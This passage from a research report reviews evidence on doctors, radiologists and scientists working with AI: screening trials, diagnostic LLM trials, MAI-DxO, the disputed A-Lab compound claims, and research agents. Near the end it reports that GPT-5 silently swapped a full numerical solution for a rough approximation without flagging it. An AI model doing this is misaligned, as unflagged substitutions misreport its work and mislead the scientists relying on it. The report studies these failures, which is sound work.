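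Radiologists would have 57% fewer scans to read, but their reading time would fall by less. In the AI group, they spent an average of 39 seconds on a scan tagged as normal and 67 seconds on any other. This implies that scans tagged as normal took up about 46% of their reading time.

The 20 missed cancers amount to about one in every 7,700 scans tagged as normal. This count excludes cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed, which only follow-up can reveal. The model also assumes that radiologists would read the remaining scans as before. Cancer would be about two and a half times as common among those scans, and radiologists who knew this might recall women more readily.

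MASAI did not test this arrangement, because a radiologist read every scan. Its cut-off would also be a poor way to decide which scans to leave unread, since one in eight screen-detected cancers scored below 10 in the retrospective study. A more cautious option is to replace only the second radiologist. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, which Eisemann and colleagues cite, one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women.

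AI can also identify women who need more attention after radiologists have judged their mammograms normal. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes a randomised trial that invited women with a negative mammogram and an AI score in the top 6.9%. Half then had an MRI scan, which provides evidence that a mammogram doesn't.

### When radiologists see every prediction

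The screening studies provide little evidence on how radiologists weigh an AI's opinion against their own. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested this with 227 professional radiologists and the chest X-rays of 324 past patients. The radiologists judged some cases with the AI's predictions and some without. Independently of whether they saw the predictions, they sometimes received the patient's history, including the doctor's notes and laboratory results.

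The AI, CheXpert, estimated the probability of each finding from the X-rays alone. For the reference standard, the researchers averaged the probabilities given by five experienced chest radiologists and counted a finding as present if the average was above 50%.

The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and a statistical formula that combined its predictions with theirs did even better. Yet seeing the AI's predictions did not significantly improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, even though their estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's. Receiving the patient's history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

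The effect depended on how confident the AI's prediction was. When the predicted probability was close to zero, radiologists who saw it became more accurate. When it was in the middle of the range, they became less accurate and made more wrong decisions about treatment or follow-up. Too few cases had very high predictions to be sure of the effect in that range.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with two errors. They describe each radiologist's belief in log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the finding is present. The model that best fits the data is approximately

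belief with AI = 0.26 × evidence from AI + 0.88 × belief without AI.

Someone who used the information correctly would give both terms a weight of 1. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of only about a quarter, a pattern the researchers call automation neglect. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reanalyses the same data alongside its own experiment and also finds automation neglect.

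The second error is that radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same image. Suppose 10% of patients have a finding. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and estimates a 20% chance that this patient has it, and the AI then gives 40%. She treats the AI's estimate as new evidence and, because it is well above the usual 10%, raises her own to 32% by the formula above. But the AI may have reacted to the same shadow. If only 15% of patients with this combination of estimates have the finding, she should have lowered her estimate to 15%.

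The data contain many such cases. In 22.5% of assessments, treating the AI as independent pointed the radiologist in the wrong direction, and seeing its prediction increased her average error by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another 52.4%, she was likely to move in the right direction but perhaps too far, and her average error rose by 0.032. In the remaining 25.1%, her average error fell by 0.095. These changes nearly cancel out, so the average effect was close to zero.

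PRAIM's design avoids some of this difficulty, because Vara provides no assessment of uncertain scans and shows its alert only after the radiologist has judged the scan. That may help explain why radiologists found more cancers with it, but the studies differ in too many other ways, including the disease and the program, for the comparison to confirm this.

### Dividing cases instead of sharing them

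Agarwal and colleagues then asked who should decide each case: the AI, a radiologist, or a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. They assumed that a radiologist's time costs $10 per patient and varied the cost of missing a finding. Their main example was airspace opacity, a white area on the X-ray where the lung should look dark.

If a missed finding costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. As that cost rises, radiologists should decide more cases, up to 51%, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, it did better alone than a radiologist who saw its prediction. Radiologists did better than the AI when it was uncertain, but seeing its prediction made their performance worse. They also took about 4% longer with the AI.

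A radiologist can add a good deal when the AI's output is uncertain, as it is here, but the image is clear to experts. This seems to conflict with the chest X-ray study by Elangovan and colleagues, where radiologists' lead over models mostly shrank on contested cases, but those were cases on which experts disagreed.

The case for dividing the work between radiologists and AI depends on radiologists continuing to make the same errors. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI if radiologists combined the evidence correctly. In the experiment, 48% of radiologists improved with AI, although participants had seen only 50 sample predictions beforehand. Longer experience or better training might increase that share. CheXpert also dates from 2019, and a newer program could change which cases are worth giving to a person.

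Radiologists' reliance on AI changes with experience. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists across more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced a program that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The radiologists initially rejected 30% of the clots the program flagged, but by the second year they rejected 12%. Some still rejected about half, while others accepted nearly all of them.

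The number of scans rose by 16%, each radiologist's monthly volume nearly doubled, and patient mortality did not change. These figures don't show that radiologists found more clots. Radiologists may have rejected fewer of the program's flags because they had learned when it was right, or because they had stopped checking it carefully, a risk that a later section examines with deliberately wrong advice on mammograms. Researchers would need to know which accepted and rejected flags were correct to distinguish between these explanations.

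## Do doctors diagnose better with a language model?

The chest X-ray program in the previous section estimated the chance of each finding on a fixed list. A doctor with a new patient has to come up with the possible diagnoses herself, and an LLM can help because it can suggest diagnoses for any case described in words. In three of the four randomised trials described below, doctors did better on written cases with a language model than without one. Doctors with a model did not do better than the model alone in any of the four.

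### A first trial with little gain

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 American doctors to two groups (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). One group could use ChatGPT Plus, which ran GPT-4, alongside their usual reference works and web searches. The researchers told the other group to use only the usual resources and no language model.

Each doctor had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. The cases were unpublished, so GPT-4 could not have seen them in training. For each case, the doctor named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Graders who did not know which group the doctor was in scored every part. A score of 76% therefore means that the doctor earned 76% of the available points, not that they diagnosed 76% of the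 patients correctly.

The median score was 76% with ChatGPT and 74% without. After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, the gap was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). *Augmentation or erosion* points out that this range rules out a large benefit but not a modest one, so the trial does not show that the chatbot made no difference.

GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, 16 points above the doctors without it. The confidence interval for that lead is wide, from 2 to 30 points, partly because the researchers ran the model only three times on each of six cases. They wrote the model's prompt carefully, refining it over several attempts, while the doctors received no training in writing prompts and 14 of the 50 had used the chatbot once or never.

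Even so, doctors gained little from being able to consult a language model that scored much higher than they did. They may have asked it poor questions, stuck to their first impression or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted that impression. The trial did not test any of these explanations.

### Who gives an opinion first

Some of the same researchers then built a tool for doctors to work with, described in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026). They gave GPT-4 standing instructions to analyse a case independently and then compare its analysis with the doctor's. The tool produced a table showing where the two agreed and disagreed, with a short criticism of each diagnosis.

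The trial ran from December 2024 to January 2025 with 70 doctors and the same six cases. In one group, the AI gave its opinion first. In the other, doctors wrote their own answers, pasted them into the chat with the case, then kept or revised them.

Doctors scored 85% on average when the AI went first and 82% when it went second. Doctors in the second group had scored 75% without AI, before they saw its opinion, so some of their gain could come from looking at the case again. The 85% comes from a different group of doctors, so a second look can't explain the gain from 75% to 85%.

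The overall 3-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, but the researchers had designed the trial to detect a gap of 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient's care, doctors scored 8.9 points higher when the AI went first (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

After seeing the AI's opinion, doctors in the second group improved their score for the diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. Eleven of the 12 drops were by one point out of four, while 29 of the 52 gains were by two or more. Nearly all the doctors said the AI's recommendations made them more confident in their list of diagnoses, so confidence was a poor guide to which revisions were mistakes.

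The result may have been weaker when the AI went second partly because the model copied the doctor's diagnoses, even though it was instructed to analyse the case before considering them. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, Everett and colleagues checked how often the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses. It did in 3% of cases when the model had not seen the doctor's answers, and in 48% when the doctor had pasted them in. A doctor who wants an independent second opinion from a chatbot is therefore better off leaving her own diagnosis out of the first message. But when the AI goes first, the doctor may adopt its view even when it is wrong.

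Everett and colleagues credit the gain over the 2023 trial to the tool's design, since doctors without AI and the AI alone each scored about the same in both trials. But their trial had no group using ordinary ChatGPT. Their participants also had more experience with chatbots, and a facilitator showed them how to enter a case. Either of these could explain part of the improvement.

### What the comparison doctors could use

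*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* reports a much larger gain, on complex written cases of kidney disease. Doctors who saw a fixed set of AI suggestions included the right diagnosis in their top three 57.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% for doctors without help and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone. Doctors rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the suggestions.

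The three diagnostic trials gave their comparison groups different resources:

| Trial | Resources without AI | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General cases, ordinary ChatGPT | Reference works and web searches | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Same cases, custom GPT-4 | Reference works and web searches | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% |
| Kidney cases, fixed AI suggestions | None | 37% | 58% | 77% |

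The first row gives the median share of the available points, the second gives the average share, and the third gives the share of cases with the right diagnosis in the top three.

The 20-point gain on kidney cases reflects both the AI's suggestions and the benefit of having any help at all, so a textbook or a web search might have produced some of it. A hospital whose doctors already use such resources should expect a smaller gain from the AI than the kidney trial suggests.

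The second and third trials show augmentation, and none of the three shows synergy. In the second trial, the doctors' scores did not differ significantly from the AI's, but this is weak evidence that they were equal, partly because the AI's 87% is based on only 30 answers. The AI also proposed seven next steps in no particular order, while the doctors could give only three. The graders counted the first three on the AI's list, so a version that ranked its suggestions might have scored higher.

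*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled trials from across medicine and also found that people with AI did not always do better than AI alone. AI saved no time on average in the three studies that measured it. It improved the quality of medical notes, but about 26% to 36% of them still contained factual errors. The researchers describe the evidence as preliminary and highly uncertain.

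### How good the models are alone

Models have improved since GPT-4. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) tested two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o1-preview and its successor o1. In one experiment, o1-preview worked on 143 difficult teaching cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2021 and 2024. It listed the correct diagnosis among its possibilities in 78% of cases and ranked it first in 52%.

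News stories may quote a higher figure, 97.9%, from the same experiment, but it also counts answers that the graders considered very close or merely helpful. The model may also have seen some of the cases in training. Its accuracy was 79.8% on cases from before its training data ended and 73.5% on later ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but judging by the percentages, only about 34 cases were from the later period, too few to rule out a modest advantage from having seen the earlier cases.

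A model that is good at naming a disease from a full description may not be good at judging a new fact. For example, o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o on the script concordance tests described earlier.

Brodeur and colleagues also ran the emergency department experiment mentioned earlier. They chose 76 patients at random from a hospital in Boston and took the text of each patient's record at three points. The model o1 and two senior specialists in internal medicine each gave up to five possible diagnoses. Two other doctors then graded the lists without knowing who or what had written them, and they could seldom tell. The table gives the share of patients for whom a list contained the right diagnosis or one very close to it:

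| Stage | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 67% | 55% | 50% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 72% | 62% | 53% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 82% | 79% | 70% |

The model's lead at triage is notable because these were ordinary patients with unedited records. But two doctors at one hospital can't represent the profession, and the two graders gave the same score to only 54% of the lists. The experiment also didn't test whether o1 would have helped the doctors, because none of them used it.

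When a patient arrives, emergency staff mainly have to decide how urgent the case is, what to do immediately and whether to admit the patient, so the right diagnosis is only part of what matters. They must also consider dangerous conditions, even unlikely ones. In a separate test on 18 responses to training cases, o1-preview included a median of 92% of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, which was not significantly better than doctors or GPT-4. Narang writes in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* that the study's results do not suggest AI systems are ready to practise medicine.

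### MAI-DxO and the price of a diagnosis

In October 2026, Microsoft published results in *Science* for a system that has to request the facts of a case, rather than being given them as in the cases above. The Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, or MAI-DxO, has a language model play several doctors who challenge one another's ideas, ask questions, order tests and revise the list of diagnoses as answers arrive.

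Microsoft tested the system on 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 325 records of emergency patients. Each case started with a short description. A second AI, the gatekeeper, had the full record and gave out a fact only when the system or a doctor asked for it. Each test ordered added to an estimated bill.

MAI-DxO was right on 83.2% of the journal cases, while generalist doctors were right on 36.1%. On the emergency cases, the scores were 80.3% and 46.8%. *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) also reports that doctors without reference materials scored 22% on the journal cases. The system's score is nearly four times that, which explains the headline, but only 2.3 times the 36.1% scored by doctors who could look things up.

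These doctors worked alone. According to UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, specialists or medical teams would normally review cases this hard, but the comparison included neither. A family doctor who suspects a rare blood disease, for example, can refer the patient to a haematologist. The 36.1% therefore measures how generalists do without colleagues, not how often a hospital would reach the correct diagnosis.

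Most of the system's accuracy came from the underlying model. Infobae's *Microsoft afirma que su IA diagnosticó casos médicos complejos más del doble* (2026) reports that GPT-5 without the simulated panel was right on 78.9% of the journal cases, at an estimated cost of $8,400 per case. Adding the panel cut that cost by about $3,000 and raised accuracy by only about four points. On the emergency cases, the panel made almost no difference to cost or accuracy. It helped a weaker model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, far more, raising its accuracy from 46.4% to nearly 69%.

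*Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026) reports that the system's estimated testing costs were between a third and a half of the doctors'. This saving may matter more than the four points, because a doctor could raise her accuracy by ordering every available scan, but that would be expensive and risk false alarms.

### What written cases and simulations leave out

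In the trials by Goh and Everett, other clinicians had already collected the facts that the doctors were given to reason about. A written case might mention that a patient with a fever recently returned from a region with malaria. In a clinic, the doctor learns this only if the doctor thinks to ask and the patient understands the question and remembers the trip. A doctor reading the written case can also infer that the trip may matter, because the writer chose to mention it.

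When a doctor pastes such a case into a chatbot, the model therefore benefits from another doctor's work. Its 92% score in the first trial measures reasoning from good notes. If the doctor's own notes left out the trip, the model would have to ask about it or risk missing malaria.

MAI-DxO does have to ask for information, but the gatekeeper is an easier source than a patient. It retrieves facts from a finished record, whereas a patient may forget, misunderstand or feel embarrassed. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), the preprint that introduced the benchmark, says the gatekeeper can make up a plausible result for a test the real patient never had, so that the case continues without revealing that the request was unusual. If a doctor orders a scan that the original team never considered, the result is therefore an AI's prediction, which may differ from what a real scan would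 have found.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a test closer to a conversation. Doctors spoke aloud with a simulated patient, a version of GPT-4o that answered only what they asked and volunteered no clinical reasoning. It also declined requests for advanced tests, as a small practice might have to. Doctors therefore had to gather the history themselves, but the patient answered instantly and could not be physically examined. As in the kidney trial, the comparison doctors had no outside diagnostic aids.

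Brodeur and colleagues note that clinicians also use what they see and hear, such as how distressed a patient is. Their experiments gave both the doctors and the model only text. This handicapped the doctors more, because at the bedside they could have seen that a patient was pale and struggling to breathe. A text-only model could have used that information only if someone had written it down.

Some of these omissions favour doctors rather than AI. A doctor in a study has no patients waiting and can concentrate on one case for ten minutes. On a busy night, doctors may do worse than they did in the study, while staff fatigue doesn't affect a model's answer. Only a trial in working clinics can show which effects matter more.

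### Pooling independent opinions

Doctors and models can also list possible diagnoses separately, with a formula merging the lists. This way, doctors don't have to judge when the AI is right, which doctors in the trials above did imperfectly.

Merging lists of possible diagnoses helps even when all the lists come from models. *Combining Insights From Multiple Large Language Models Improves Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024) counted an answer as correct if the right diagnosis was among the top five. Single models were right in 59% of cases on average, groups of two in 69%, groups of three in 75% and groups of four in 78%. Accuracy also rose when GPT-4, the best of the models, was left out, from about 55% for one model to 70% for three.

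Suppose a patient has disease B. One model lists A, B and C, in that order, and another lists D, B and A. We merge the lists with the weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 used earlier for the dermatologists' diagnoses. A gets 1.33 points, while B and D get 1 each, so A is the models' combined answer. A doctor then lists B, E and F. B now has 2 points and becomes the combined answer, although neither model put it first.

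The doctor's list helps because she made different mistakes from the models. If she had read the first model's list before writing her own, she might have put A first and B second. A would then have 2.33 points to B's 1.5, and the merged answer would be wrong. Everett and colleagues' results show that a model can also copy a doctor's answer when it sees it. A clinic that wants to pool opinions should collect them separately.

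Some evidence suggests that doctors' lists of possible diagnoses add information that models lack. *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions* reports a 2025 study by Lam and colleagues in *The Lancet Digital Health*, which found that pooled input from doctors improved how models ranked diagnoses in complex cases. A strong model's suggestions also prompted doctors to reconsider possibilities. The number of cases and the doctors' experience limit how far these results apply. Pooling takes more work than a single consultation because several doctors must review the same patient, so a hospital might reserve it for cases that remain unsolved.

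### Choosing a treatment

A diagnosis usually has a right answer, even if nobody knows it yet. A decision about what to do next often doesn't. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, the preprint of a trial later published in *Nature Medicine*, illustrate this with a patient whose scan happens to show a 2-centimetre lump in the upper part of a lung. Such a lump has a high chance of being cancer. The best next step could still be any of these:

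- an immediate biopsy, if the patient is in hospital and unlikely to return
- a scheduled biopsy, if the health system can reliably arrange one
- a PET scan, which shows how active the tissue is, if the patient is reluctant to have an invasive procedure
- repeated scans over time, if the patient has a limited life expectancy

The researchers randomly assigned 92 doctors to work through five cases of this kind with or without GPT-4. For each case, a panel of five experts had written a scoring guide that gave points for every answer they considered reasonable. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average, and those without it scored 35.7%. After adjustment, the difference was 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, about the same as the doctors who used it.

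A full score would require listing every reasonable point, so these low percentages don't mean the doctors failed. The scores are also hard to interpret, because the guide did not subtract points for wrong answers and language models tend to write at length. The researchers acknowledge that doctors with GPT-4 may have scored higher just because they wrote more. Those doctors also spent about two minutes longer on each case, so some of the gain could come from extra thought.

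GPT-4 helped doctors significantly in this trial but not in the diagnostic trial. That difference doesn't establish that models are more useful for treatment decisions. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* cautions that the tasks, the scoring and the available information all differed. The intervals also overlap, and a true gain of 5 points would fit both trials.

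Brodeur and colleagues later gave the same five cases to o1-preview, which had a median score of 89%, more than twice that of doctors with GPT-4. The model was much better at producing answers that experts consider reasonable, but the scores don't measure whether it would choose well for a particular patient. An answer that explained when to use each of the four options for the lung lump could earn more points than one that chose the option the patient wanted.

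The choice depends partly on what the patient will accept. Two people with the same scan and the same risk of cancer may reasonably decide differently, because one can't bear uncertainty and the other dreads a needle in the lung. A doctor can ask about preferences that aren't in the record, but so could a model. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* cites research in which AI systems took medical histories through conversation and built rapport. The five written cases can't show whether doctors are better at learning what patients want, because there was no patient to consult. Researchers would have to compare the resulting plans with patients' wishes to find out.

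### Trying it in clinics

Penda Health, which runs primary and urgent care clinics in Nairobi, has used several kinds of decision support with real patients. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how Penda began with decision trees in its electronic records, which gave clinicians reminders about some common conditions. These rules could not cover the variety of problems that clinicians saw in a day. Penda then introduced the first version of AI Consult, a language model that commented on a visit when the clinician asked. A later version warns the clinician about possible mistakes.

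The change matters because a clinician who is confident in a wrong diagnosis won't consult a tool that answers only when asked. A warning can alert her to a possible error, much as the safety net did for radiologists in the German mammography study. But it can also interrupt her when she is right, and clinicians who get too many false warnings may learn to ignore all of them.

Penda's staff audited 100 randomly chosen cases from the first version and found some improvements in care after clinicians received the AI's comments. An audit of that size can reveal common problems but not rare ones. Even if reviewers found no harmful advice, the true rate could be as high as about 3%.

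Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients who agree will use the system alongside their normal care, and researchers will compare its recommendations with their doctors' decisions. Real patients, who may forget details or leave them out from embarrassment, will replace the gatekeeper. Where the system and the doctor disagree, researchers will need test results or follow-up to tell which was right. Measuring whether the system improves doctors' diagnoses would require another trial, in which only some doctors see its advice before they decide.

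## What do automated laboratories and research agents get wrong without scientists?

Automated laboratories and research agents can run experiments, analyse the data and write up the results with little human help. Many of their known mistakes are errors of interpretation, such as naming a compound that the data don't identify, answering a different question from the one intended, or presenting a known result as new. Scientists have usually found these mistakes after the work was done, sometimes after publication. For mathematical proofs, a computer can do part of the checking. Few studies have tested whether human feedback during the work prevents errors of interpretation.

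### The A-Lab's claim

The disputed count of 41 new compounds came from the A-Lab, a self-driving laboratory in Berkeley, California. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) defines a self-driving laboratory as one that selects, carries out and analyses experiments by itself within a set domain.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, gave the A-Lab 58 target compounds that calculations predicted to be stable or nearly so, including 52 for which they knew of no earlier synthesis. Programs trained on published recipes chose the starting powders and temperatures. Robots mixed the powders, heated them, ground the product and measured its X-ray diffraction pattern. If less than half of the product was the target, the laboratory tried another recipe. In 17 days it tested 355 recipes, of which 37% worked,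 and the researchers reported that it made 41 of the 58 targets. People then made two more by regrinding or reheating some of the failed samples.

The laboratory had no measured patterns for its targets, so it simulated them from computed crystal structures. Machine-learning models compared each sample's pattern with these simulations and with known crystals, and estimated what the sample contained. Another program then checked the answer by Rietveld refinement. This method calculates the pattern that a proposed mixture of crystals would produce, and adjusts details such as the size of the crystals' repeating units until the calculated pattern is as close as possible to the measured one. A common measure of the remaining mismatch is

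*R*wp = √[ Σ *w*(measured − calculated)² / Σ *w*(measured)² ],

where the sums run over all points in the pattern and *w* gives more weight to the more precise ones.

According to the supplement to the paper, whose corrected title is *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, training rewarded the refinement program for lowering *R*wp and penalized it for crashing the software or taking too many steps without improvement. The training data were eight patterns, all from samples of one compound, Li₂MnO₃. In a test on three mixtures of two other compounds, the program recovered roughly the right proportions. Neither the training nor the test required it to choose between two crystals with nearly the same pattern, and a low *R*wp doesn't rule out another crystal that fits equally well.

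### How one pattern can fit two structures

Many of the A-Lab's targets contained two metals that can occupy similar positions in a crystal. Each metal has its own positions in an ordered structure, while the two share the same positions at random in a disordered one.

A row of equally spaced atoms shows how this affects the X-ray pattern. If atoms A and B alternate, the row repeats every two atoms. If they are mixed at random, the main pattern is the one that a row of identical, average atoms would give, which repeats every atom. The longer repeat of the ordered row produces extra peaks. Atoms scatter X-rays roughly in proportion to their number of electrons, *f*. The waves from A and B reinforce each other in the main peaks and partly cancel in the extra ones, so

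strength of extra peaks / strength of main peaks ≈ [ (*f*_A − *f*_B) / (*f*_A + *f*_B) ]².

Magnesium and nickel ions have 10 and 26 electrons, so the extra peaks would be about 20% as strong as the main ones and easy to see. The tin and antimony ions in some A-Lab samples have 46 electrons each, so the extra peaks almost disappear. An expert with only this pattern can't tell the two arrangements apart either.

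The same problem occurs in real crystals, which are more complicated. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared the predicted ordered compound of tin, antimony, lead and oxygen with a known disordered version. Their calculated patterns were almost identical. The A-Lab had reported five lead compounds of this family, and other researchers had described disordered versions of all five in the 1980s.

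For another target, MgTi₂NiO₆, ordering would add no peaks and would change the heights of the existing ones only slightly. Leeman and colleagues fitted the A-Lab's pattern adequately with the known disordered compound and 2% nickel oxide. They accept that very careful measurement of the peak heights might still reveal the ordered compound, but they argue that when a known material explains the data, a claim to have made a new one needs further evidence.

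Sometimes the pattern does settle the question. Ordered Mg₃NiO₄ should produce a peak at an angle of about 21.1°, and the sample's pattern had none. The sample's repeating unit also had the length expected of a random mixture. That length changes almost in a straight line from 4.214 ångströms for pure magnesium oxide to 4.1718 for pure nickel oxide. The A-Lab's value was 4.20311, which implies a nickel share of

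(4.214 − 4.20311) / (4.214 − 4.1718) = 0.26,

close to the one-quarter in the recipe. Chemists have studied such mixtures for years. Mg₃NiO₄ was also one of the two compounds that people had made by reworking failed samples, so human help with the synthesis had not prevented the mistake in interpretation.

### What the re-analysis found

Leeman and colleagues re-examined all 43 reported products and concluded that none was new when the paper appeared. They counted four types of error among the 36 products that contained more than 50% of the target by weight:

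| Error | Products affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measured one very poorly | 18 |
| The structure used for the fit differs from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the metals are ordered, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| The compound itself was already in the main crystal database | 3 |

Some products had several errors, and only CaFe₂P₂O₉ had none. According to the A-Lab paper's supplement, other researchers described a natural mineral with that composition in a paper published after the A-Lab team first submitted theirs.

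The second error came partly from trying to account for disorder. When an ordered structure fitted badly and the A-Lab team suspected disorder, they refined the pattern with a disordered version. This improved the fit, but in most of these cases the disordered version was a known material.

The re-analysis used knowledge of how compounds form as well as the diffraction patterns. For the target KMn₃O₆, the A-Lab's fit missed some major peaks. Leeman and colleagues noted that a similar known compound, K₀.₃MnO₂, forms when potassium permanganate breaks down above 800 °C, and that the A-Lab had heated its sample to 1,000 °C. The known compound's pattern reproduced the main peaks. For Ba₂ZrSnO₆, they accounted for the unexplained peaks with two known compounds and two unreacted starting powders. The starting powders made up about a third of the sample, a sign that the reaction had not finished.

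The critics don't claim that their own fits are definitive. They reconstructed the measurements from published graphs, which lowered the quality of the data, and they had to estimate some properties of the instrument. Their case is therefore stronger where an expected peak is missing, as with Mg₃NiO₄, than where two structures fit about equally well.

### The correction

The A-Lab team responded in Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026), *Author Correction*, a correction to the original paper. They explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform and replaced "novel" with "inorganic" in the paper's title. They also removed Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, which had been in the training data by mistake, leaving 57 targets and 40 reported successes.

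Szymanski and colleagues then re-analysed the 40 patterns by hand. They judged that the platform had been right about 36 and that X-ray diffraction alone could not settle the other four. These are not the same 36 products as in the critics' count. The success rate fell from 71% (41 of 58) to 63% (36 of 57). Reviewers checked this re-analysis after the original paper's publication, so it carries more weight than an unreviewed reply.

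The two sides are now fairly close on novelty. The revised supplement lists earlier reports of materials related to most of the targets, and many of those materials are disordered versions of the targets. For K₂TiCr(PO₄)₃, for example, it cites a 2002 paper on a crystal of the same composition in which titanium and chromium share positions. The two sides still differ on identification. The correction confirms 90% of the reported successes, while the critics found very poor fits in half of the successes they counted.

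The manual check changed the platform's classification of four compounds, but it doesn't give a simple accuracy score for the automated reading. Experts on both sides read the patterns by hand and reached different conclusions, partly because they disagreed on whether a disordered version of a target counts as a success. Checking only the reported successes also can't reveal a compound that formed but that the program failed to detect.

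A chemist who approved each result in 2023 after looking at the same fit might have repeated some of the errors. Leeman and colleagues recommend testing known compounds as alternative explanations, making purer samples, measuring which elements are present, and using another technique where X-rays can't distinguish two structures. They also want better automated refinement and predictions that allow for disorder. Dara, described earlier, helps test known compounds by listing every combination of crystals that fits well, but it only covers crystals in its library.

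### Agents that do open-ended research

Other research agents work mainly on a computer, reading papers, writing code, analysing data and drafting reports. These tasks often have no single right answer, so researchers usually ask specialists to judge the results.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one case with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results. The original authors knew the problems well, but they may have preferred their own approach. Two cases are enough to show that good engineering doesn't guarantee good research, but too few to show how often agents fail.

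An evaluation of Kosmos, an agent that alternates between analysing data and reading papers, shows which parts of a report most need checking. In *Kosmos* (2025), Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues had independent scientists check individual statements from its reports. Overall, 79.4% were accurate, but the rate depended on the type of statement:

| Type of statement | Accurate |
|---|---|
| Results of data analysis | 85.5% |
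| Claims about the literature | 82.1% |
| Syntheses that interpret the findings | 57.9% |

A scientist can check an analysis by rerunning it, or a citation by looking up the paper. Checking an interpretation takes more judgement, because she has to decide whether the evidence supports it and whether something else would explain the findings. If she only has time to check part of a report, she is most likely to find errors in the interpretations, but another scientist may disagree with her about them.

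An agent's analysis can also contain errors that don't show in the finished report. *Position* (Emami, Willard and colleagues, 2026) describes a physicist who used GPT-5 to model how burning spreads through nuclear fusion fuel. The model helped build the simulation and explain its results, but it sometimes replaced a full numerical solution with a rough approximation without flagging the change. The physicist noticed and rejected these substitutions. In another case, a complexity theorist writing a paper with Gemini 3 Pro corrected a false assumption in a lemma, a smaller result used to prove the main one.

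Emami and colleagues present both cases as human–AI synergy, but neither includes a measurement of how the person or the AI performed alone. The cases do show experts catching particular errors that could otherwise have ended up in a paper.

Reviewers can miss even simple errors in a finished paper. Emami and colleagues cite a later check of papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, which found 100 invented references in 51 of them. A reviewer could have found any of these with a search, but would first have had to suspect that the cited paper didn't exist.

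### Right answers to the wrong question

Mathematics makes it easier to separate errors of reasoning from errors of interpretation. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, and an online database records which are still open. Google DeepMind's *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026) reports what happened when an agent tried 700 problems that the database listed as open. The agent checked its own answers and kept 212 that it considered potentially correct. Mathematicians then reached a clear verdict on 200 of them:

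| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The proof was fundamentally wrong | 137 | 68.5% |
| The proof was valid but answered a misread question | 50 | 25% |
| The proof was valid and answered the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

Eight of the 13 problems in the last row already had solutions in the literature, and the answers to the other five seemed to be new. The agent's own check let through about 14 unsuitable or wrong answers for every one that answered the intended question.

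The 50 misread questions resemble the underspecified cases described at the start. Suppose Erdős asked whether infinitely many pairs of numbers have some property, but forgot to exclude pairs in which the two numbers are equal. If every equal pair has the property, a one-line proof answers the question as written. A mathematician who knows the subject would see that Erdős can't have meant to include those pairs.

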